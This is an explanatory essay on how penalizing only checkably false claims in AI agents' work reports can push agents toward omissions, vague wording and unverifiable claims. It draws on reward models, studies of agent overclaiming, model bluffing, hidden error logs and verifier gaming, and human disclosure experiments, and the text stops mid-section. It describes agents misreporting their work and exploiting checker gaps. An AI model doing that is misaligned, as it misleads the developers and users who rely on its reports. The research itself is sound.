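# How AI agents shift to vague, unverifiable or missing claims when only checkable falsehoods are penalized

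## Agents' reports and the penalty for false claims

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps. At each step, the model issues a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and a tool carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model stops. The record of all commands, results and messages is the agent's trajectory. At the end, the agent usually writes a report of what it did and what resulted.

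Developers can check that report against the trajectory and the files the agent left behind, and in training they can deduct reward for false claims. But they can only penalize claims that these records show to be false. An agent can still mislead by omitting a failure, by wording a claim too vaguely to be refuted, or by describing things that nobody recorded. Training with this penalty may therefore teach agents to misreport in these ways.

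### Why people rely on the report

A user could read the whole trajectory instead, but few do. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that as people hand over longer tasks, they stop making each decision and start overseeing an agent that makes them, and the agent can do more than they can follow. The evidence about any one decision is also scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

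Developers hand a task to a coding agent and use its report to decide what to accept and what to look into. A later agent that resumes the work in a fresh session also depends on such reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

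In one of their cases, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrongly claimed that this ensured the tables would exist when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent checked its routine again only after the user objected, and found that the code threw away every database command because each one began with a comment.

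### Five reports on one bug fix

An invented example makes the options easier to compare. An agent has to fix a bug in the code that retries failed payments, and then run 40 tests. It edits the code and runs them: 37 pass, and three, all of them tests of retries, fail. It tries nothing on the staging system, the copy of the live service on which developers try out changes before customers meet them. It could then write any of these reports:

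- **A:** "All 40 tests pass."
- **B:** "37 of 40 pass, three retry tests fail, staging untested."
- **C:** "I updated the retry logic."
- **D:** "Retry handling should now be more robust."
- **E:** "I reviewed every edge case carefully and customers will see fewer duplicate charges."

A is plainly false, and B is honest. C is true but omits the three failures. D is so vague that no test result could refute it. E describes the agent's effort and an effect on customers that nobody has observed.

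### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a number called the reward. An update to the model then makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The update weights each response by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, so two responses with the same reward get the same weight, however different they are.

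A coding agent's reward usually comes from tests. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a reward of 1 if the agent's work passes the task's verifier, which for software tasks is the project's own test suite, and 0 if it fails. The scheme deducts small amounts for malformed commands (0.1), stopping too early (0.1) and steps that end in a tool error (0.05). None of these terms depends on what the agent writes about its work. In the payment example, the verifier returns 0 for all five reports because three tests fail.

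A developer might instead ask a language model to judge the result, but a judge that trusts the agent's account rewards good prose. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term *false success* for a claim of completion that contradicts the state of the environment. It attributes the failure of model judges to their treating confident closing language as evidence that the agent finished. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent's product is a document. A weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% where the source data give 78%, yet it passes a check that the file exists and can also pass a model judge.

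### The mismatch penalty, step by step

A mismatch penalty lowers an agent's training reward when a claim in its report contradicts the recorded state of the environment, so part of the reward depends on whether the report is true.

The checker first splits the report into claims it can test one at a time. Report B contains three: 37 of 40 tests pass, the three failures are retry tests, and nobody tried the change on staging. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for assessing claims about an agent's work from its trajectory, does this by dividing repeatedly until each part is a single atomic claim. Without the split, a checker judging the report as a whole could easily miss one false sentence among nine true ones.

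Each claim is then checked against command logs, file changes and test results. Some checks are mechanical. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent read each file it was asked to review by searching its tool output for at least one line found only in that file. Other claims need interpretation. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program compares an exact claim, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value, while a model judges an interpretive claim after seeing only the claim and the passage cited for it. The claims in that system come from a second model that investigates the agent's work, but an agent's own claims could be checked the same way, without showing the judging model the confident paragraph around them.

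Comparing a claim with the evidence yields one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the evidence confirms it, *contradicted* if the evidence rules it out, and *undetermined* if the evidence does neither. Research on automated fact-checking uses the same categories under other names; *Veri-R1* (2025) calls them SUPPORT, REFUTE and NOT ENOUGH INFO.

A supported claim can still be false. Sun and colleagues altered software so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed the existing tests, for instance by replacing an exact-match scoring rule with one that accepts similar meanings. A checker that had only those tests would probably accept a claim that the scoring follows the documentation.

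Finally the verdicts become reward. In the simplest version each contradicted claim costs a fixed amount and the other two verdicts cost nothing. The five reports then come out like this:

| Report | What the evidence holds | Verdict | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three failures in the test log | Contradicted | Yes |
| B | The same three failures, and no command run on staging | Supported | None |
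| C | An edit to the retry code | Supported | None |
| D | Nothing that measures robustness | Undetermined | None |
| E | A list of files opened, but no measure of care and no data on customers | Undetermined | None |

The penalty does separate A from B, which the test score could not do. It does not separate B from C, D or E.

### Claims the checker cannot settle

Verification coverage is the share of a report's claims that the checker can compare with evidence. If the checker can mark seven of a report's ten claims as supported or contradicted, coverage is 70%. Reports A, B and C have full coverage, and D and E have none. The agent therefore partly controls coverage through what it writes. Coverage counts only the claims in the report, so the three failures that C leaves out don't lower it.

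Coverage is incomplete even in favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had challenged and that agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. When the researchers checked the records to work out what was wrong with each claim, they had to leave 56 (about 14%) unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work the claim described. These claims were about software, where logs are plentiful, and users and agents had already agreed that something was wrong with them.

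An undetermined claim is normally not penalized, which is reasonable because a gap in the evidence may be the fault of the logging and not of the agent. The instructions in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* state the principle: "Missing evidence creates uncertainty, not falsity."

Chen and colleagues built a training reward on much the same principle, but for language models answering questions rather than for agents. Their system retrieves web documents relevant to the prompt, and a second model looks for contradictions between those documents and the response. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. A response that the documents don't address therefore gets the same reward as one they confirm. So does "I don't know", which the researchers intended because they hoped to teach models to admit ignorance. They also tried a variant that rewards the share of claims the documents do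 not contradict. The variant was attractive because a failed search does no harm. If every retrieved document is irrelevant, every response gets the same reward.

Some checkers are stricter. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* rejects a claim when it cannot retrieve the cited source, for example when an agent says it emailed a report. Yang and colleagues label a claim unfaithful if it asserts more than the records establish, even if nothing proves it false, though a missing test alone is not enough for that label. Both rules are used to check finished work. In training, they would also penalize an honest agent whose logs happen to be incomplete.

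### What counts as a lie

Any such check needs a definition of a false report, and the wording determines which reports pass. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) give a careful definition in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They audit agent runs that a benchmark has already scored, and they count a report as a lie if it claims success on a run they have proven to be a failure or makes a specific claim about the output that the saved output contradicts. By "lie" they mean only that the report was false, not necessarily that the agent knew it was.

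The audit uses a program to search the agent's last message for wording that claims success. The auditors then run the benchmark's grader again on the saved output, because a comparison with the original score could mistake a grading error for a false claim. If the message claims success and the second grading proves a failure, the signal is 1. If the message claims success but the grader cannot run again, the claim stays unconfirmed. In every other case the signal is 0. No second grading was possible for 11 of the 108 tasks in the main study. On messages from one of the agents, the program's detection of success claims had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.91 when compared with the consensus of human annotators.

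This procedure gives report A a 1, since A claims success on a run with three failing tests. B correctly gets a 0. C also gets a 0 under the written definition, because it claims only an edit, and the saved code contains that edit. E gets a 0 because its claims are about care and future customers, and the saved output doesn't contradict them. D's value depends on the list of phrases the program searches for, since readers might disagree about whether "should now be more robust" is a claim of success. The honest report therefore gets the same value as at least two of the misleading ones.

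This rule is defensible for an audit because requiring proof keeps false accusations rare, and because Sediqin and colleagues trained no agent against it. Other definitions are broader. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, and they add a separate category for reports that do not disclose a gap in the work. They can identify these omissions because they know in advance which files the agent had to read, and so which gaps an honest report would mention. A checker that knew the user cared about failing tests and staging could flag C in the same way.

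### Displacement

Suppose 100 runs all end like the payment example, with three tests failing. Before training with the penalty, the agent writes report A in 40 runs and report B in 60. After training, it writes A in 5, B in 60, and C, D or E in the other 35. Contradicted reports have fallen from 40 to 5, but the number of misleading reports is still 40, since C, D and E are misleading too.

This is displacement, a fall in contradicted claims matched by a rise in misleading reports that the checker does not catch. If the 35 reports had turned into B instead, the penalty would have worked as intended, but the checker's count would still be 5 in 100. The reward signal does not distinguish the two outcomes because it contains no information about C, D and E beyond the absence of a contradiction.

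This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number of contradicted claims may be a fair guide to honesty at first, but a much poorer one once an agent's reward depends on it.

Displacement can also be partial. If 25 of the 35 former A reports became B and the other ten became C, D or E, the agent would mislead its user in 15 runs out of 100 instead of 40. This is an improvement, but the checker would still count only 5 of those 15.

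## Why a penalty on checkable falsehoods moves misreporting elsewhere

The reward for a report can shift misreporting elsewhere even if the agent doesn't plan it, as long as the grader doesn't see everything the agent did. Let g be the credit the grader gives a report, p the probability that the checker catches a false claim in it, and L the penalty for a caught claim. The report's expected reward is g − pL.

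The credits in the table, like the payment example, are invented, and they assume a grader who likes good news. A ("All 40 tests pass") gets 1.0, and E, which claims careful review and happier customers, gets 0.8. B is honest but gets only 0.3 because it reports that three tests failed. The checker catches A's false claim 60% of the time and never catches anything in the other four.

| Report | g | p | L = 0 | L = 1/3 | L = 1 | L = 1.5 |
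|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false claim of success | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B: honest | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C: omits the failures | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D: vague | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| E: effort and effects | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without a penalty, A has the highest expected reward. That reward is 1 − 0.6L, so it falls below E's 0.8 once L exceeds 1/3. D overtakes A at L = 1/2 and C does at L = 2/3, but B does not until L = 7/6 (about 1.17). At L = 1.5, A's expected reward is only 0.1, and B still ranks below C, D and E.

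No penalty, however large, makes honesty the best choice, because L enters the formula only through pL and p is zero for the last four reports. E stays 0.5 ahead of B whether L is 1.5 or 1,000.

A real checker also makes mistakes, and most of them would lower B's reward. B specifies a count, a kind of test and a system, so a faulty log could contradict it, while no log is relevant to E. If the checker wrongly flagged B in 5% of cases, B's expected reward at L = 1.5 would drop from 0.3 to 0.225, and raising L would lower it further.

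This describes real training only if graders give credit to vague or incomplete accounts of success and the model writes such accounts often enough for the reward to reinforce them. The agent must also, in some sense, have the information it leaves out. Otherwise it is not withholding anything and could not have written B.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, critics of a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

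In the model, the best bonus rate for the measured task is a fraction whose numerator is B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort rises on the unmeasured task. When the two tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, or even zero or negative if the unmeasured task matters enough.

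Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in an extreme case, the best contract for a home contractor contains no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing without those. The contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that limit, does not mind how the time is divided between tasks. Under a fixed wage, the contractor therefore follows the homeowner's instructions about both speed and the unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all the attention to speed, which makes the job worthless.

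An agent writing a report has to avoid claims that the records contradict and tell the user what matters, but only the first task is measured. The two compete because saying less is an easy way to avoid contradiction. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to leave the report out of the reward and rely on whatever honesty the model has from earlier training.

That conclusion is too strong for most agents, because the proof requires the measured part to be worthless without the unmeasured part. Report C is poor, but it probably does less harm than A. A developer who reads "I updated the retry logic" may run the tests, but one who reads that all 40 pass probably won't. So a penalty that only turned A into C could still be worth having.

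### Where the grader's credit comes from

The credits in the table depend on what the grader believes about the things it cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's attempts and training fits a reward to their choices. The paper assumes that the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the attempt by its expected value under that belief. Training then maximizes how good the attempt looks, which can differ from how good it is.

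They define the overestimation error as the amount by which the evaluator's score exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error as the reverse. A policy (a model's way of choosing actions) shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if it raises both the average overestimation and the evaluator's score. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces underestimation while lowering the true value, for example by showing the user excessive logs to prove that it did the work. Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Under that assumption, a policy that maximizes the evaluator's score but not the true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximizes the true value but not the score.

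Their simplest example resembles report C. An agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that suppresses error messages. When the log shows nothing about CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns in training to hide errors. In a small simulation, the agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion the researchers had calculated. C's credit of 0.6 likewise depends on the grader not treating silence about the tests as a sign of failure.

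Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator could not see. This led to the truly best behaviour in three of four simulated cases. It failed in one version of the hidden-error example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore can't show which of the two they would prefer, even when the algorithm models the evaluator correctly.

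Their analysis assumes that the evaluator's view depends only on the environment. They mention the case in which the agent tells the evaluator what happened as an additional problem, but don't analyze it. A written report gives the agent more ways to shape the evaluator's view than suppressing an error message does, so their theorem supports the argument about reports only by analogy.

It is less clear how much credit real graders give to vague claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion, which supports the high credits for A and E. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may rate a disclosed gap below a claim of complete work, but they did not test this.

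A developer can also partly avoid the problem by scoring only the tests. All five reports then get the same credit, and the penalty lowers the reward only for A. B and E get the same reward, so which of them replaces A depends on the model's existing habits.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a training experiment on explanations, shows how little a model can learn from a reward that depends only on the final decision. Every response in a group soon earned the same score, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model no signal. The quality of the explanations, measured by an exact check, fell slightly from 0.731 to 0.714.

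### How often the model writes uncheckable reports

Training can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally. In a group of eight reports at L = 1.5, four A and four B, the average reward is 0.2. B is above the average and A is below it, so the update favours honesty. If an E replaces one B, the average rises to about 0.26, and B's advantage shrinks to 0.04 while E's is 0.54. With three A, three B and two E, the average is 0.35, which is above B's reward, so the update works against B.

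The same penalty can make one model more honest and another more evasive, depending on how often each writes reports like E at the start of training. It may also make a model more honest early in a run and undo that later.

Models differ in these habits. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Grok-4.6 failed to mention a gap in its reading, without claiming a complete review, in 54 of 100 runs, and falsely claimed a complete review in 8. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 of 100 runs and never left a gap unmentioned without making that claim. At least on this task, a mismatch penalty would have many silent reports to reinforce in Grok-4.6 and hardly any in Claude Opus 5.

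One experiment tested whether an agent finds the evasion by itself. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, had an agent design machine-learning pipelines and state its reasons, such as which data features matter. A checker tested each claim by reversing it, such as by removing the feature, and measuring how much performance fell. The score was the average fall over the claims, which gives an agent a reason to state one safe claim instead of eight.

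Raising the weight of this score to more than 100 times its earlier level did not make the agent state fewer claims. When it was told how the scoring worked and instructed to state fewer, it cut its claims by 18–35% on four of six datasets, so it was able to state fewer but had not discovered this on its own.

This is weak evidence of safety, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Their procedure searched over at most 38 proposals per run and did not update the model's weights, and the feedback never included the number of claims. When the agent could query the checker before committing to its claims, it stated fewer claims and a higher share of them passed on four of the six datasets. Most of these shifts were no larger than the variation between identical runs, but on one dataset the number of claims fell by 42%.

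*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* did update the weights, and the model found a gap in the checker within 150 steps. The model had to cite the features that determined a decision, but a weakened checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient. The model learned to cite more features than it needed, in one case eight when three were enough, because a long enough list is always sufficient. Its score from the weakened checker rose to 0.940, while the exact measure of the same explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure instead raised that measure to an average of 0.871. The study tested a language model's explanations, not an agent's reports, and its weakened checker rewarded saying too much, whereas a mismatch penalty rewards saying too little.

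### When verifiable rewards teach a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) is the most detailed study of how such a contest ends in training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained language models on tasks with two possible answers, only one of which the reward checks. In the coding version, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward r only if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns a fixed reward b without any check, even when the function is buggy and the answer is a bluff.

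Let q be the model's success rate at producing examples that work (the paper writes it as p). The attempt then earns an average reward of qr, and the bluff earns b. The training algorithm rewards each response relative to its group, so in any group that contains both, the bluff becomes more likely relative to the attempt when b is larger than qr. Honesty should therefore persist when qr/b is above 1.

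The fuller condition is qr/b > 1 + κ, where q is now weighted towards the items on which the model still gives both answers. The term κ is the effect of training on the functions that really are correct. The model learns to answer "correct" on those, and this carries over to the buggy ones. The effect is strongest at the start and fades as the model settles on an answer for the correct functions.

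Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple form of the condition in seven settings: four based on the logic language Datalog, two on code, and one on school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the items where bluffing was possible. No run with qr/b above 1 ended in collapse. In runs just above 1, the rate of honest answers first dropped, on code almost to zero, and then began to recover as κ fell.

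Runs with qr/b below 1 could end up honest or dishonest because two effects compete. Bluffs replace attempts, but a checker that rewards only valid attempts also makes the model better at them, which raises q. If q rises far enough before the attempts disappear, honesty recovers. In one Datalog setting, with qr/b at 0.95, all four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps, as q rose from 0.77 to about 0.87.

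As a control, they replaced the checker with a lottery that paid for honest answers at random, with the same average payment at the start but no reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived and two were undecided.

Raising the reward for honest answers eventually backfired. With qr/b at 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74% before training, because they had learned to call too many functions buggy. Starting with a high reward and lowering it later also helped. In a harder Datalog setting, models first trained on a reward for valid answers alone stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where models trained at that level from the start fell to 4–15%.

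The school mathematics setting comes closest to a mismatch penalty. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. It was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the average reward for answering was 0.701 − 0.299λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 2.3. Above that point, the penalty on checkable errors should teach the model to claim ignorance, which nobody can check, even on problems it would probably get right.

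At a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs answering at most 3% of the problems. In a single run at about 3, the model kept answering. It may have improved enough to make answering worthwhile again, but the researchers ran no lottery in this setting to confirm that.

In the payment example, the checker always confirms B, so q is 1, r is B's credit of 0.3, and b is E's credit of 0.8. The ratio is 0.375, which is far below the threshold and does not depend on L. Improvement helped restore honest reporting in the experiments, but it would not do so here. A more skilled agent would fail fewer tests, so its truthful reports would earn more, but B would still earn only 0.3 on the runs where the agent failed.

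The models in these experiments were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and trained for at most 200 steps. The researchers placed each threshold between a ratio at which runs collapsed and one at which they survived, and they tested most of these ratios with only one run each. None of the tasks involved an agent describing its own work, and outside the mathematics setting the researchers rewarded unchecked answers instead of penalizing false ones.

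### Whether the agent has the information it leaves out

When an agent reviews files, its transcript often contains information its report should have included. Smyth and colleagues evaluated 1,140 runs, and in 774 of them the agent did not open every file it had to review. In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent claimed a complete review even though its transcript listed the files it had opened.

That does not prove that the agent consulted the list when it wrote the report. Several of these agents also delegated parts of the work to subagents, and according to the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An agent that trusts a careless subagent may be misinformed rather than evasive.

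Before training with the reward, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to separate Datalog problems whose goal follows from the rules from those whose goal does not. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. It still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly in 92–99% of pairs, but with its original cutoff it misclassified 55–98% of the problems whose goal does not follow, matching the models' answers. Training had shifted the internal signal but left the distinction intact. This supports calling the behavior bluffing for one small model on one logic task, but the finding may not hold for a coding agent that has filled its context with thousands of lines of logs.

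*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on training capable agents to answer honestly, argues that an objective based only on behaviour cannot directly reward an agent for saying what it believes. Such an objective can reward true answers, and an agent that maximizes this reward will say what it thinks is most likely to be true. However, evaluators make mistakes. Honesty may still be the best policy if the mistakes are random noise, but an agent that can learn what causes them may do better by exploiting them.

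An agent can learn where a checker has gaps because the gaps are the same on every run. If the checker misses claims about care or customers, the agent has thousands of attempts to learn which sentences won't be penalized.

### Direct evidence from training agents

Searches of research preprints found no training run that penalized agents' reports for contradicting the state of the environment and tracked whether the reports became vaguer or left more out. The searches did not cover company system cards or news reports, and a company may have run such an experiment without publishing it.

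In the closest published experiment, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*) trained a customer-support agent that looks up records and rules before it replies, asks a question or hands the conversation to a human. One version of the reward counted only precision, the share of the answer's factual claims that the retrieved evidence supported. Another combined precision with coverage, the share of verified claims from a human operator's reply that the agent's answer also contained.

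| Reward | Answers flagged as unsupported or rule-breaking | Responses that met the customer's need | Responses that were text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

The agent trained on precision alone made fewer unsupported claims, but it met the customer's need 6.5 percentage points less often and gave slightly fewer answers in text. The model predicts changes in this direction, because an agent says less that is useful when it loses credit for wrong claims but not for omissions.

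The comparison still falls well short of a test. The reward was stricter than a mismatch penalty because unsupported claims lost credit even when nothing contradicted them, so the agent could not avoid a penalty just by being vague. The claims were about bonuses and deadlines rather than the agent's own work, and the researchers did not measure vagueness. Their offline measures also predicted live performance poorly. In offline tests, the agent they finally deployed, which was trained on a more elaborate reward, met the customer's need 71.5% of the time, against 80.4% for an agent trained to imitate a stronger model. With real customers, however, the deployed agent closed slightly more conversations without a human operator, and reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of its conversations, against 3.1% for the other agent.

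## What people do when only some of their statements are checked

There is no direct test on agents, so the closest evidence comes from economists and psychologists who have studied the same choice in people. Much of this work starts from an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. If nobody can lie and readers treat silence as bad news, everyone ends up disclosing what they know.

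### Why silence should give the secret away

Suppose every restaurant in a city has a hygiene score of 1, 2 or 3, and each score is equally common. An owner can show the certificate or hide it, but cannot forge one. Customers estimate any score they can't see, and the owner wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

If every owner hid the certificate, customers would estimate the average score, 2, so an owner with a 3 would do better by showing it. Once those owners do, customers know that a hidden certificate is a 1 or a 2 and lower their estimate to 1.5, so owners with a 2 now do better by showing theirs. Only owners with a 1 still hide their certificates, and they gain nothing by it because customers infer their score.

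If readers of agents' reports reasoned like this, a checker that caught every false claim would be enough. An agent that wrote Report C in the payment example, "I updated the retry logic", would gain nothing by not mentioning the tests, because the reader would assume they had failed.

The argument fails if some customers don't infer that a hidden score is low. Suppose half of them assume that a hidden score is average and estimate 2, while the other half correctly estimate 1. An owner with a 1 gets an average estimate of 1.5 by hiding the certificate and 1 by showing it, so the owner hides it. The argument also requires customers to know that a certificate exists. If some restaurants have never been inspected, an owner with a 1 can pass for one of them. Similarly, a user who doesn't know whether an agent ran any tests can't tell whether it is hiding bad results.

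Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Withholding was therefore a reasonable choice for senders, because silence misled some receivers.

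### True but vague

In this example, a restaurant owner with a 2 has nothing to gain from silence but might gain from truthfully saying "2 or better". Sceptical customers would read this as a 2, while customers who take it at face value would guess 2.5, the middle of the range. If half the customers are of each kind, the average estimate is 2.25.

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) ran an experiment on this possibility with 158 participants in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a randomly drawn number from 0 to 5 and a receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. The experiment had two versions, and senders could not lie in either. In one, with 80 participants, the sender could name any range that contained the number. In the other, with 78, the sender could only state the exact number or stay silent.

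When senders could send only exact numbers, they almost never disclosed a 0 or a 1, disclosed a 2 about 40% of the time, and disclosed higher numbers more than 80% of the time. When they could use ranges, senders holding a 2, 3 or 4 most often gave the range from their own number up to 5, which is the vaguest flattering message that is still true.

Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range, which was usually right, and at the exact middle. On a scale from 0 (the bottom of the range) to 1 (the top), the average guess was 0.25 and the average true number was 0.13, counting silence as the full range. Deversi and colleagues classified 43% of receivers as naive, meaning they guessed the exact middle in at least 15% of the rounds in which they saw no exact number.

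Requiring exact messages reduced the naive receivers' errors, but it also made senders stay silent more often. Senders disclosed something in 51.5% of rounds when they had to be exact and in 75% when they could be vague. For receivers as a whole, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers looked only at the 70% of rounds in which senders had played the strategy the theory predicts, but they chose that restriction after seeing the data.

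### Vague messages in place of lies

Neither of these experiments lets anyone lie, so they can't show whether vagueness replaces lying. *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) allowed lies and varied only whether vague messages were also available.

Two players, a leader and then a follower, decide whether to invest in a joint project. Only the leader knows whether the project's value is low (0), middle (0.75) or high (1.5). At the middle value, each earns 90 points if both invest and 40 if neither does, but a player who holds back while the other invests earns 100. A follower who knows the value is middle therefore has a reason to hold back, while one who knows only that it is equally likely to be middle or high does better by investing. So the leader gains by hiding the middle value.

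In one treatment, the leader had to send a message naming a single value, which could be false. In another, the leader could also name several values, such as "0.75 or 1.5", or send a blank message. Each treatment had 32 participants, who played 21 rounds with changing partners. These are the messages leaders sent when the true value was 0.75:

| Message | Single values only | Vague messages also available |
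|---|---|---|
| The true value, stated exactly | 28% | 28% |
| A false single value | 72% | 32% |
| Several values, or blank | not possible | 40% |

False statements fell by more than half, but the share of exact, true statements did not change, so leaders had replaced lies with vague statements. Displacement would produce the same pattern in an agent's reports. A checker that counted false single values would have recorded a large improvement.

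The vague messages also succeeded in getting followers to invest. When the value was high, leaders stated it exactly in more than three-quarters of cases, so a vague message suggested a lower value, but followers missed this. After the leader had invested, followers invested in 71% of cases when the message was "0.75 or 1.5", 79% when it was blank and 87% when it was "1.5", and the differences were not significant. The researchers calculated that a follower who saw the leader invest and say "0.75 or 1.5" would have earned more on average by not investing.

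Players met only others in their own group of eight, so each treatment has just four independent observations. The leaders risked no fine for lying. They moved to vague messages because these were available, so the experiment shows a preference for vagueness over lying rather than a response to checking.

### Politicians after a fact-check

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, studied a response to checking outside the laboratory. With Pagella Politica, the leading Italian fact-checking organization, they followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before, then randomly chose one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter. The researchers compared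 these ten politicians with others the organization had not checked or had not yet checked.

| Statements per week | Average before the fact-check | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| All verifiable statements | 1.73 | −0.42 (not significant) |
| All statements | 52.17 | −6.53 (significant only at the 10% level) |

The fall in incorrect statements lasted for up to eight weeks. Some of it may be chance, since a politician who has just made a false statement will often make fewer the next week anyway. To test this, the researchers ran 1,100 simulations in which they treated other politicians who were eligible in the same weeks as if they had been fact-checked. Incorrect statements also fell in these simulations, but on average by less than half as much, and never by as much as after the real fact-checks.

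Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians replaced incorrect statements with silence or with unverifiable ones, but their numbers support silence better. If all statements fell by 6.5 a week and verifiable ones by 0.4, unverifiable ones fell by about 6. Unverifiable statements did make up a larger share of the total, but on these averages the share would rise only from about 96.7% to 97.1%. An earlier version of the paper (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2022) reported that politicians became less likely to make any verifiable statement in a given week. In the 2026 version, this fall is 15 percentage points and just misses the 10% significance level.

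The number of correct statements barely changed, so the fact-checks did not noticeably deter politicians from making true, checkable claims. But with ten treated politicians, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall in such claims.

### Liars and details that can be checked

Psychologists have looked for the same avoidance to catch liars. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher proposed that liars want to give details to sound honest but know that any detail could expose the lie, so they give details that nobody can check. A suspect might mention a rabbit in the park but not the name of a friend who was there. In their 2014 experiment, truth-tellers gave an average of 17.9 checkable details and liars gave 7.0. The difference, 1.14 standard deviations, is large for research on lying.

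Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated the experiment in Amsterdam with 72 participants and preregistered predictions. Liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while truth tellers spent 15 minutes on their usual business around campus. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming innocence, knowing that an interviewer would look for checkable details.

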